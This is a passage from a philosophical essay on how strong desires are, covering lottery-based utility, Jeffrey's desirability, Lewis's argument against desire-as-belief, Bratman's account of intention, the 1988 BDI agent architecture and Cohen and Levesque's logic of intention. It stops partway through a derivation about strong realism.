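Burdman makes a similar point about timing, citing a 1998 study of smokers by Juliano and Brandon. The smokers reported stronger cravings when the experimenters led them to expect a chance to smoke soon. Burdman thinks the higher ratings reflected this expectation and not a stronger desire. The ratings alone don't show this, because someone who identifies a craving with how it feels could say that the expectation made the smokers want cigarettes more. The study still gives researchers who measure desire by self-report a reason to hold expectations constant.

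Another approach ties the strength of a desire to what people feel when they get what they want. A woman who told herself she did not care about a promotion may learn how much she wanted it from her joy at getting it. But a friend who is temporarily depressed may want her to do well and still be unable to feel joy at her news.

If the strength of a desire depends on valuation, that valuation may be explicit or implicit. On the explicit version, the more firmly someone believes that a thing is good, the more she desires it. Michael Stocker's example of a depressed man counts against this, because the man believes he deserves nothing good and strongly wants bad things to happen to him. The implicit version comes from the reward theory of desire that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. On that theory, to desire something strongly is to treat it as a large reward, which has a large effect on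 learning. The man's brain may therefore treat as rewarding what he judges to be bad. Burdman accepts the power to shape learning as one dimension of strength but denies that it is the essence of strength. He adds that the theory fits best with the surprising view that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire.

Burdman also accepts motivational force as a dimension of strength, but it mainly concerns desires that are active at a given moment. A pregnant woman who does not usually like strawberries may suddenly crave them. Her craving can be intense and send her straight to the shop even though she has no lasting disposition to want them. A student's desire to graduate continues even while she sleeps. Burdman adds persistence and recurrence to describe the strength of standing desires like hers.

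A persistent desire lasts and withstands pressure. Professional athletes continue to want to compete despite hours of daily training, strict diets and constant stress. Recurrence is how often a standing desire becomes active. Renata, a teenage guitarist, thinks several times a day about the electric guitar she wants, compares models, plans how to raise the money and finds it hard to think about anything else. A desire can recur often without moving anyone to act. Someone may keep thinking about how she wants a war to end, yet feel no inclination to act because she is sure that nothing she did would help.

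Addiction shows how far the dimensions of a desire's strength can diverge. The disposition to crave a drug lasts for years, even when the person knows the drug has caused harm, and the cravings recur very often. But smokers, drinkers and others in studies of craving rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale, and they can typically resist any single craving. Some questionnaires measure both the frequency and the intensity of cravings.

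These examples are good evidence that no single sign of a strong desire is enough. They are weaker evidence that strength is several things, because Renata's recurring thoughts could be an imperfect sign of a single underlying quantity, as the parent's readiness to act seems to be. Burdman's claim is about people's ordinary concept, and he acknowledges that he knows of no experiments on it. If he is right, "Ana wants the concert more" can be true in one respect and false in another. She may have thought about the music all week, yet feel more drawn to the sofa at half past six. His account doesn't specify how much recurrence would offset a given amount of felt attraction, and he holds that only the purpose of the comparison can make one dimension more relevant than the others.

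### Measuring strength with lotteries

Decision theorists avoid choosing among these dimensions by starting from preferences between options. Suppose Ana ranks the concert first, dinner with friends second and staying in third. Any three numbers in descending order can represent her ranking, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 2 and 1. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, do not show whether dinner is nearly as good as the concert or barely better than staying in.

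Numbers that only rank outcomes also can't be used to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances between options by using lotteries. To apply it to Ana, give the best option, the concert, a utility of 1, and the worst, staying in, a utility of 0. Then offer her a choice between dinner for certain and a lottery that gives her the concert with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home. If *p* is close to 1 she will take the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she will take dinner. Suppose that she is indifferent when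 *p* is 0.6. The lottery's expected utility, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and added up, is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6,

and since she likes dinner exactly as much as this lottery, dinner also has a utility of 0.6. Had she held out for a 0.95 chance of the concert, dinner would have been almost as desirable as the concert.

The method depends on assumptions about her preferences. The forum post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* lists the standard ones as a weak ordering, continuity and independence. A weak ordering combines the first two conditions below:

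1. **Completeness.** Of any two options, including lotteries, Ana prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If she likes dinner at least as much as staying in, and the concert at least as much as dinner, then she likes the concert at least as much as staying in.
3. **Continuity.** Some probability of the concert makes the lottery exactly as good as dinner.
4. **Independence.** If she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with the same third option.

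Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a utility function on which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Philosophers dispute whether a rational person has to meet all of these conditions. Many reject completeness, because someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Transitivity has a well-known defence. Suppose that Ana would swap staying in for dinner and dinner for the concert, but also prefers staying in to the concert. She would then pay a small sum to swap the concert for staying in, which would leave her where she started but with less money, and someone could repeat the trades until she had none. The expected utility rule, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, has drawn both empirical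 and conceptual criticism. One difficulty is that if Ana dislikes having her evening depend on a draw, she may demand a better chance of the concert, and the figure of 0.6 will then reflect her dislike of gambling as well as her liking for dinner.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant gives another scale that represents her preferences equally well. Here the second scale is ten times the first, plus ten:

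| | Staying in | Dinner | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second scale | 10 | 16 | 20 |

The concert has about 1.67 times the utility of dinner on the first scale and 1.25 times on the second, so neither ratio measures how much more strongly Ana desires the concert. The ratio of the gaps stays the same, since the step from staying in to dinner is one and a half times the step from dinner to the concert on both scales. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. To say that one desire is twice as strong as another, someone first has to decide what counts as zero, such as the agent's current situation. In the example, zero only marks the worst option on the list, and Ana wants to stay in even though staying in has a utility of 0.

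For the same reason, the numbers cannot be used to compare the strength of different people's desires. A friend of Ana's may rank the three evenings as she does and be indifferent at the same 0.6. Ana could still long to go to the concert while her friend considers it only the least bad option. So two people can have identical utilities and differ greatly in how intensely they feel a desire or how often they think about the music.

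### How beliefs change the degree of desire

Ana knew the chances in the lottery. More often, how much someone wants a thing depends on her own estimate of what it would bring. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built this into his measure of desirability. Let a world be a complete way that things might turn out, and let *u(w)* be how good the agent considers world *w*. The desirability of a proposition A is then

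*V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × u(w)*,

where the sum runs over all worlds and *P(w | A)* is the probability of *w* given that A is true. *Supposition and Choice* offers a picture of this kind of probability. Imagine a person's beliefs as mud spread over a table, with more mud on the possibilities that she thinks more likely. To suppose that A is true, wipe away all the mud outside the region for A and leave the rest where it is. The probability of a world given A is its share of the mud that remains.

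Suppose a picnic is worth 8 to Ana if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, and her going does not affect the weather. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.25, the picnic's desirability is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6. When a new forecast raises her estimate to 0.5, the desirability falls to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. She now wants the picnic less only because she thinks rain is more likely, since a dry picnic and a wet one are each worth as much to her as before.

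The change can affect what she does. If lunch indoors is worth 5 whatever the weather, she prefers the picnic at the first forecast and the lunch at the second, and the two are equally desirable when the chance of rain is 0.375. An observer who saw only her choices might conclude that she had come to like picnics less. The value of a single, completely specified world depends only on *u*, so a new forecast does not change it.

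*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) adds two qualifications. First, Jeffrey's theory gives a looser scale than lotteries do, because an agent's preferences do not fix a unique pair of probabilities and desirabilities in it. Second, the formula measures how desirable it is that A be true, which may differ from how good a choice it would be to bring A about, because an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. For this reason, David Lewis preferred a causal theory for evaluating choices, but he considered Jeffrey's formula adequate for desirability.

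### Lewis's argument against equating desire with belief

Jeffrey's formula requires both probabilities and values. A simpler theory could do without separate values by identifying the degree of a desire with the degree of belief that its object is good. Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988) opens with a case that makes this tempting. A department has to hire either Neiss, your old friend, who is affable and fair-minded, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume will say that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which lacks the enthusiasm of your "warm" desire to have Neiss as a colleague.

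The opponent may answer that this cold desire is just the belief. According to what Lewis called the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. This equality fails in the example of Ana's reliable friend from the discussion of good-based theories. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) sets out the simplest general form of Lewis's argument against the thesis. Let A again be the proposition that Ana goes to the concert and G the proposition that her going would be good, with desirability on a scale from 0 to 1.

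1. By the thesis, *V(A) = P(G)*, and this holds whatever Ana learns.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This premise is called Invariance.
3. If Ana learns A and revises her beliefs in the standard way, her new degree of belief in G is *P(G | A)*. By the thesis, this is also the new desirability of A.
4. By Invariance, the new desirability equals the old one, so *P(G | A) = P(G)*. In other words, A and G have to be probabilistically independent.
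5. Ana may learn something that makes A and G dependent. The thesis then fails, unless she refuses to revise her beliefs properly.

The reliable friend's news has the effect described in the fifth step. A and G were independent at first, but once Ana learns that at least one of them is true, *P(G)* rises to about 0.67 while *P(G | A)* stays at 0.5. The fourth step requires them to be equal. Hájek and Pettit observe that weakening the thesis to say that desire is nearly equal or proportional to belief does not help, because the difference can be large and in either direction.

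Jeffrey's formula supports Invariance. When Ana learns A, she rules out only the worlds in which she stays at home, and these contributed nothing to the sum for *V(A)*.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that Invariance is plausible only when the facts and their value are independent. They separate propositions about plain facts from propositions about what is good. If a person's beliefs about the two are independent, they stay independent when the person learns plain facts, and both the thesis and Invariance hold. The friend's news, however, links whether Ana goes to whether going would be good. Bradley and List argue that once she accepts such a link, it is unsurprising that learning one should change her evaluation of the other.

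They illustrate this with a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. He would prefer a standard of athletic excellence that favours high jumpers. If he learned that he was going to run a fast 100 metres, he might prefer one that favours sprinters, so his evaluations would depend on his beliefs about the facts. Someone who avoids the problem this way must give up the idea that the values in Jeffrey's formula stay fixed while beliefs change, as they did in the picnic example.

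Bradley and Stefánsson also reject Invariance, because it conflicts with the standard version of Jeffrey's theory. That version gives a desirability of 0 to any proposition that is bound to be true. Once Ana is certain that she is going, A is only as desirable as such a proposition, so its desirability drops to 0 however much she wanted to go. The conflict arises from where the theory places its zero, which preferences alone do not determine. Rejecting Invariance does not save the simple thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson give a separate counterexample to every version of it that allows only two levels of goodness.

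Two levels of goodness are too few in any case, because someone who is 0.75 certain that a picnic would be good has the same degree of belief whether a dry picnic is worth 8 to her or 80. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed instead that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If a dry picnic is worth 8 and the chance of rain is 0.25, the picnic's expected goodness is 6, as in Jeffrey's calculation. Broome held that Humeans and their opponents could both accept this proposal. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

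Bradley and Stefánsson maintain that the desire-as-belief thesis is consistent with decision theory as long as the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. Hájek and Pettit had defended the thesis with a similar idea. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then new evidence can change which proposition "going would be good" expresses, and Lewis is no longer comparing the agent's belief in the same proposition before and after the evidence. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make the shifting proposition a claim that going is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the anti-Humean they defend set out to connect desires with beliefs and never claimed that those beliefs would be about objective goodness.

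## Bratman: desires influence action, intentions control it

At half past six, Ana stops comparing the concert with the sofa and buys a ticket. She may want to hear the music no more than she did at noon, but she has now made up her mind. A measure of how much she wants each option does not explain this change. Michael Bratman built a theory of action on the difference that making up one's mind makes.

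Bratman holds that ordinary desires only potentially influence conduct, whereas intentions control it. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) quotes his example of wanting to go to the Tanner library at noon. This may be his strongest desire about the afternoon, yet at noon he may still be wondering whether to take the time off and go to a concert. If he instead intends to go to the library, he treats the question as closed and goes unless something relevant has changed.

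An intention is more than an especially strong desire. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. If Nora decides to take the left of two identical tins of tea, she now intends to take it, even though she still wants it no more than the other.

### What an intention adds

People and machines need intentions partly because deliberation takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, allow that an agent with unlimited computing power might calculate at every instant which action had the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time to calculate this, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the calculation's assumptions. The agent can save time by deciding some questions in advance.

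This works only if intentions resist reconsideration, because an agent that kept reopening its decisions would save nothing. But as Meyer and colleagues note, an agent drops an intention when it has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has given up the larger intention it served.

An intention also gives further reasoning a definite problem. Once a woman has decided to read a certain book today, she can compare the library with the bookshop instead of surveying everything she might do with her day. Bratman and colleagues stress that plans usually start out incomplete. She may decide to buy the book before thinking about the route or how to pay, as long as she fills in those details in time.

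Intentions also rule out incompatible options. If she intends to pay for the book in cash, she cannot also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. If she intends to buy the book but has not decided how to pay, she can still plan to spend the cash at lunch and pay for the book by card. An agent that settles details early therefore excludes more alternatives.

Bratman calls a person's intentions strongly consistent if she could carry them all out in a world where her beliefs are true. Ana's intentions must be consistent in this way, though her desires need not be. It would be irrational for her to intend both to go out and to stay in, because nobody could plan the rest of an evening around both.

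### The video-game argument

Bratman used this difference to argue against the Simple View, his name for the claim that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. His example begins with a video game player who guides a missile towards a target. She is skilled, but the game is hard and she doubts she will succeed. If she hits the target in the way she was trying to, she hits it intentionally.

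Now suppose she is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. She hits target 1 and misses target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally, and she was trying just as hard to hit target 2. So if she intended to hit target 1, she also intended to hit target 2.

Finally, suppose she knows that the games are linked. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the machines shut down if she is about to hit both at once, so she cannot hit both. She plays both games anyway, because the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

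Some illustrative numbers show why this can be sensible. Suppose that each missile is on course with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and that both would arrive at the same moment. If she plays one game, she wins with probability 0.3. If she plays both, she wins when exactly one missile is on course, which has a probability of

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

On these assumptions, playing both is better whenever the chance for each missile is below 0.5.

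Suppose she hits target 1. She does so intentionally, so the Simple View implies that she intended to hit it and, by symmetry, that she intended to hit target 2. Since she knows she cannot hit both, having both intentions would be irrational. But her strategy is reasonable. Bratman concludes that she has neither intention and that the Simple View is false. She may intend to *try* to hit each target, which she can do.

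A defender of the Simple View could answer that the only thing the player does intentionally is hit one of the two targets. Bratman agrees that this would be plausible if she had a single gun and only enough skill to aim at the pair. But in his example, she steers each missile by watching its own target, and she stops when she sees that she has hit target 1 in particular. The defender could also answer that the reward justifies her in intending to hit each target despite the inconsistency. Bratman replies that she only needs to try to hit each one to pursue the reward.

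Bratman's argument requires only that a rational person's intentions be compatible with each other and with her beliefs. It does not assume that people believe they will do whatever they intend. He doubts that they always believe this, because he might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bike, he may well forget.

The example is a problem for designers who require an agent's goals to be consistent. The player has chosen to pursue both hits, and each guides one of her hands, although she cannot achieve both. If a goal is anything an agent actively pursues, a rational agent can have inconsistent goals. A program that had to drop one of the two goals would cut its chance of winning from 0.42 to 0.3. Ana's conflicting desires are less of a problem, because once she has decided on the concert she no longer pursues her wish to stay in.

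### A reply on behalf of consistency

A designer could reply that the player has a single goal, to hit one target or the other. Steering each missile is then a means to that goal, and she can steer both at once. The program would still have to represent each hit separately to aim, but it could keep those representations inside its steering routines and check only its goals for consistency. The designer would have to know about the link and store the hits as alternatives. An agent that started with two separate goals and learned about the link later would have to merge them instead of deleting one.

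The reply is plausible because consistency matters most for goals that other plans depend on. Ana can arrange to meet a friend in the foyer because she is going to the concert. The player cannot plan her afternoon around hitting target 1, since she may well miss. It makes sense to require goals that other plans depend on to be jointly achievable, but not to require this of every outcome an agent tries for.

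*An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) offers another reply, for people who reject Bratman's separation of intending from trying. Some philosophers hold that having a goal just is intending to achieve it, so on their view the player rationally intends to hit each target. Núñez points out that they could still accept a weaker norm, which forbids someone who intends one end from intending another if she believes that *intending* the second would prevent the first.

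The player meets this norm because she does not believe that going for target 2 will make her miss target 1. She would violate it if target 2 were so easy that she was sure to hit it by trying, because she would then be sabotaging her own attempt on target 1. Núñez claims only that the known counterexamples to consistency do not refute the weaker norm, not that it is the correct one. To apply it, a program would need information about what would happen if it adopted each goal, as well as whether the goals conflict.

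### The 1988 architecture

Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this theory of planning into a design for an artificial agent. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, a library of plan recipes and the plans it has adopted. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete those plans. An opportunity analyzer proposes options when the environment changes, because a change may offer a chance to satisfy a desire or avoid a threat. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's existing plans. In deliberation, the agent weighs competing options that pass the filter and forms an intention.

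Desires help determine which changes count as opportunities and, together with beliefs, how deliberation turns out. If the agent has to abandon a plan, the desire that led to it can remain and may prompt new deliberation when an opportunity arises.

The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save no time. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it could block options that overlap in time and place with actions the agent already intends. They accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

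Because an agent makes plans without knowing everything that will happen, it sometimes needs to consider an option that the filter has blocked. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions. If a blocked option meets one of them, the agent reconsiders the conflicting part of its plan, though it may still decide to keep it. Once Ana has her ticket, the filter would block an invitation to dinner at eight, but news that her sister was in hospital would trigger the override.

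Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious if it reconsiders a plan when an incompatible option arises, and bold if it does not. They illustrate the difference with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
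| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the deliberation costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the deliberation changes nothing |
| There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse than the one Rosie brought | Keeps to the plan | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the tubes would be easy | Keeps to the plan | No, Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement |
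| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | Keeps to the plan | Yes |

No design could avoid all of these mistakes. As Bratman and colleagues observe, an agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well make the change without deliberating. Making Rosie less likely to waste time will also make it more likely to miss opportunities. If tubes are very expensive, it may be best for Rosie to reconsider whenever doing so might save one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

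The override can run without degrees of desire, because a designer can write its conditions as plain rules, such as "reconsider if you might save a tube". But choosing good rules requires some idea of how much better the alternative might be. Turning up the contrast and repairing the tube are both better than replacing the tube, so a ranking alone gives Rosie the same reason to reconsider in both cases. Suppose instead that turning up the contrast is better by 40 units, repairing the tube is better by 2, and deliberating loses 5. Reconsidering then gains 35 units in the first case and loses 3 in the second.

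Fixed rules also fail when an opportunity arises that the agent's designer didn't foresee. If an old friend turns out to be in town for one night, whether Ana should reconsider the concert depends on how much she wants to see him. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own "sensitivity thresholds", raising them after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities. To do this well, the agent would need at least a rough measure of what it had gained and lost.

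### How ordinary people tell desires from intentions

Bratman's distinction relies on judgements about examples, and other people might judge them differently. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, investigated how non-philosophers distinguish desires from intentions. They proposed that people consider whether an attitude is about the person's own action, whether it results from reasoning, and how committed the person is.

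Malle and Knobe first took nearly 400 uses of desire and intention verbs from a news database. The words after an intention verb ("intend", "plan" or "decide") referred to the person who had the attitude in 98 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for a desire verb ("want", "wish" or "hope"). Malle and Knobe then asked two samples of students, one of 109 and one of 206, to complete sentences by choosing a verb from a list. When a speaker insisted that somebody else be back by midnight, 94 percent chose a desire verb. When the speaker was the one who would be back by midnight, 82 percent chose an intention verb.

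Another pair of sentences tested the role of reasoning. When Beth needed money fast and "so" did something about buying high-risk stock, 89 percent of students chose an intention verb. When she was still afraid of losing money on the stock, only 30 percent did.

To test commitment, Malle and Knobe varied what students read about a woman who might move to Europe:

| What the sentence adds | Students choosing an intention verb |
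|---|---|
| She has already given notice | 84% |
| The move would be next year | 41% |
| The move would be some day, and has been her childhood dream | 15% |

These results fit Bratman's view that commitment distinguishes intentions from desires, although they concern how people use the words, not what the states are. The sentences also differ in more than commitment, since a move "some day" is more remote, which may be partly why 55 percent of students chose "hope". Malle and Knobe treat the falling percentages as initial evidence that people infer commitment in degrees. But the middle figure could also reflect disagreement among students who each made a yes-or-no judgement.

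Malle and Knobe further suggest, as a hypothesis for later study, that people criticise conflicting intentions but not conflicting desires.

People may infer commitment in degrees, but Carruthers argues in *The Will*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, that intentions have no intrinsic strength, although a person's values and other intentions may support them more or less strongly. If he is right, a list with no strengths attached is a reasonable way to store intentions but not desires.

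### Sinhababu's case against a separate state

Sinhababu, whose Humean theory of motivation came up earlier, denies that human intentions are a separate kind of state. He argues that an intention is a desire in the right position. On his account, it is enough for someone to intend an outcome that:

1. she desires the outcome;
2. she believes that a certain situation will arise, and that acting in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely;
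3. if she believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to start acting in that way without further practical reasoning.

The strength of a desire helps determine whether it meets the third condition. Sinhababu defines motivational force as the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action would raise the probability of satisfying it. Suppose Ana's desire for the concert has a strength of 10 and her desire for an evening at home has a strength of 6. If setting out would raise her chance of hearing the music from 0 to 0.9, the force for going is 10 × 0.9 = 9. If staying in would raise her chance of a quiet evening from 0 to 1, the force for staying is 6. Her desire for the concert can therefore cause her to act, and counts as an intention. If unreliable trams reduced the 0.9 to 0.5, the force for going would be 5, and she would intend to stay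 in.

Sinhababu argues that this account explains what Bratman thought only a separate state could explain. Desires control conduct when people combine them with beliefs about means. They also prompt further planning. For example, someone who wants to reach the library will pay attention to the bus timetable. The reason people tend not to reconsider their intentions is just that they rarely reconsider any mental state without new information.

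Sinhababu argues that existing intentions exclude incompatible ones because people form beliefs about what they will do. Suppose Mike believes at 8 a.m. that by noon he will intend to go to the library. He has no desire to go yet, but his belief already stops him from planning to be elsewhere at noon.

A critic could object that the third condition assumes what Bratman wanted to explain. It requires that a person need no further reasoning before she acts, but does not explain how she settled the question. Sinhababu's best evidence comes from cases in which intentions are unstable. Susie intends to leave Robert, and knows exactly how he will plead with her and how charming he will look. When she sees him, she changes her mind without learning anything new. Sinhababu explains that vivid images strengthen a desire, so her desire for Robert comes to outweigh her desire to keep the money he steals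 from her. On his view, an intention consists of a desire and is no more stable than that desire.

Carruthers maintains that cognitive science uses a notion of intention that does not reduce to other states. In his example, a student remembers her goal of studying for a test while she feels like playing a video game. The goal directs her attention to the textbook and suppresses competing plans. He adds that such self-control improves as the prefrontal cortex matures. The evidence suggests that felt desires and remembered goals can compete. It does not refute Sinhababu, who also holds that desires direct attention and could regard the goal of studying as a calm desire.

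The two theories also differ over the video game. Sinhababu thinks a basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line as time runs out intends to score, even though such shots rarely go in. By the same reasoning, the video-game player intends to hit each target. She wants each hit, believes that aiming makes it more likely, and acts accordingly. Her beliefs do not rule out either intention, because she does not expect to hit either target. Anyone who accepts this and thinks she is rational must give up strong consistency, perhaps in favour of Núñez's weaker norm.

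For agent designers, the dispute affects how long the strength of a desire matters. On Sinhababu's account, it matters throughout, because a change in strength can change what someone intends. On Bratman's account, an agent can follow its stored plans for some time and return to its desires when a plan fails or the override reopens a question. Sinhababu limits his claim to human psychology and agrees that artificial agents could have intentions that do not consist of desires and beliefs. A designer can therefore accept his account of people and still store plans separately to save computation. Neither account supports deleting a desire once the agent has formed an intention. On Sinhababu's account, deleting the desire would remove the intention too, and in the 1988 architecture the agent may need the desire to form a new plan if the old one fails.

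## Cohen and Levesque: goals take the place of desires

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) built a formal logic on the theory that Bratman had set out in prose. They meant the logic to provide specifications for artificial agents and to approximate a theory of human action.

Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of four simpler notions: belief, choice, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising, because Bratman had argued that intentions cannot be reduced to desires or to anything like them. Choice takes the place of desire, which is not one of the four notions. Meyer and colleagues describe such a choice as a desire that the agent has already filtered using its beliefs about what is feasible.

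### Belief worlds and chosen worlds

The logic represents attitudes with possible worlds. A world is a complete history, a single line of events from the past into the future. An agent who does not know everything cannot tell which history is actual. Her belief-accessible worlds, or belief worlds, are all the histories compatible with what she believes. She believes a statement φ, written BEL φ, if φ is true in all of them.

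Suppose that on Monday evening Ana has a cavity that does not hurt yet, and an appointment to have it filled on Tuesday. She does not know whether it will rain. She is sure that the visit would hurt, that she will have no pain on Tuesday if she stays away, and that the tram fare will go up on Tuesday whatever she does. This leaves four belief worlds:

| World | Ana visits the dentist | Pain | Rain | Tram fare rises | Chosen |
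|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The chosen worlds are the futures that Ana has settled on. She chooses a statement, written CHOOSE φ, if φ is true in every chosen world. She therefore chooses to visit the dentist. She chooses neither rain nor dry weather, because it rains in only one of worlds 1 and 2. Cohen and Levesque wrote this operator as GOAL, but others, including Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, now write CHOOSE.

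There must be at least one chosen world, and every chosen world must also be a belief world. Cohen and Levesque called the second rule realism, and Meyer and colleagues call it strong realism to distinguish it from a looser rule.

Neither rule explains how Ana narrowed four worlds to two. She may have spent a week weighing her wish to keep her teeth against her dread of the drill, but the model starts after she has decided. A second patient who loves going to the dentist could have the same chosen worlds, and no formula in the logic would be true of one patient and false of the other because of this difference in their desires.

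### From choice to intention

Cohen and Levesque build up to intention through two kinds of goal. The first is an achievement goal, which is a goal to bring about something that is not yet so:

*A-GOAL φ = CHOOSE (LATER φ) ∧ BEL ¬φ*

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true later. Ana has the achievement goal of having been to the dentist, because she gets there in both chosen worlds and believes she has not been yet.

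Because the agent must believe that φ is false, she cannot have φ as an achievement goal when she is unsure whether it is true. For example, if Ana has emailed the surgery and does not know whether the message has arrived, she cannot have the achievement goal that it arrive. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin, whose amendment Meyer and colleagues report, require only that the agent not believe that φ is already true. They also require her to choose that she will come to *believe* φ, since she can stop pursuing a goal only when she thinks she has reached it.

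A persistent goal adds commitment. In the version that Meyer and colleagues give, it is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until one of three things happens:

*P-GOAL φ = A-GOAL φ ∧ [A-GOAL φ UNTIL (BEL φ ∨ BEL (NEVER φ) ∨ ψ)]*

The symbol ∨ means "or". Ana keeps the goal until she believes she has achieved it, she believes she never will, or the escape condition ψ is met, which can be anything that would give her a good reason to stop. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call a commitment without such a condition fanatical.

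Meyer and colleagues show why the escape condition matters with the example of a student who comes home late without his key. He plans to climb over the wall, but another student arrives and opens the door. He has not climbed the wall and still could, so if he were fanatically committed, he would have to climb it.

Meyer and colleagues drop ψ from their simplified version because it is hard to prove general results about an arbitrary condition. In practice, a designer who keeps ψ has to write it by hand for each goal. If the model contained the student's desire to get indoors and recorded that he wanted to climb the wall only for that reason, a program could work out when climbing had become pointless.

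An intention is a persistent goal that the agent expects to reach through an action of her own. Meyer and colleagues' simplified definition is:

*INTEND φ = P-GOAL φ ∧ BEL (EVENTUALLY ∃a HAPPENS(a; φ))*

The second part means the agent believes she will at some time do an action *a* after which φ is true. Ana intends to have been to the dentist, because she is committed to it and expects to go there herself.

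The original definition of intending an outcome, which Creel and colleagues set out, is stricter. The agent's persistent goal is to have brought the outcome about in a particular way. Just before she acts, she must believe she is about to do something that will produce the outcome, and she must not have ruled out the way it actually comes about. This excludes some accidents, such as when Davidson's climber loses his grip out of nervousness. He does not believe beforehand that he is about to let go, so he has not carried out an intention of this kind.

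Other researchers have adjusted how closely the agent's own action must be tied to the outcome. Ana can go to the surgery, but the dentist fills the tooth. To allow for such cases, David Sadek and Philippe Bretier proposed that an agent may intend an outcome if she prompts somebody else to do something that will achieve it. They also discussed a stronger definition, under which the agent is committed to every means that she believes would work. Herzig and Longin objected that this might commit someone who intended to spend a weekend in Paris to stealing a car if a train strike left no other way to get there.

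#### Goals that come true by themselves

Munindar Singh raised three objections to the original logic in 1992, and Creel and colleagues restate them. One concerns a theorem that links persistent goals to results. Suppose Ana has a fanatical persistent goal that the city build a new concert hall. Assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, that Ana never comes to think this one impossible, and that she never believes there is a new hall when there isn't. She must eventually drop the goal, and she may drop it only if she believes that the hall exists. Since she is never wrong about this, the hall will exist, even though the argument doesn't require Ana or anyone else to do anything to build it.

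Another of Singh's objections is that, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, somebody who has just rung an alarm cannot intend to ring it again immediately. Intending an action means having a persistent goal of having just done it, which requires the agent to believe that she has not just done it. Singh also showed that an agent cannot act on two intentions at the same time unless she knows in advance how their steps will interleave.

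Creel and colleagues repair the logic by assuming that agents do not put off their goals forever, and by separating commitment to an outcome from having a complete plan for it. They also require that an agent intend each action for the sake of some expected outcome. A second ring of the alarm, for example, is for the people within earshot at that moment, so it has a different outcome from the first. This requirement partly restores the structure of Davidson's primary reason, in which a person does something because she favours what it will bring about. But the repaired logic still has no separate operator for favouring an outcome, and Creel and colleagues describe the expected outcomes as a fixed collection that comes with the model.

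### How beliefs turn into goals

Strong realism has an odd consequence, which takes three steps to derive:

1. Suppose Ana believes φ. Then φ is true in all her belief worlds.
2. All her chosen worlds are belief worlds.
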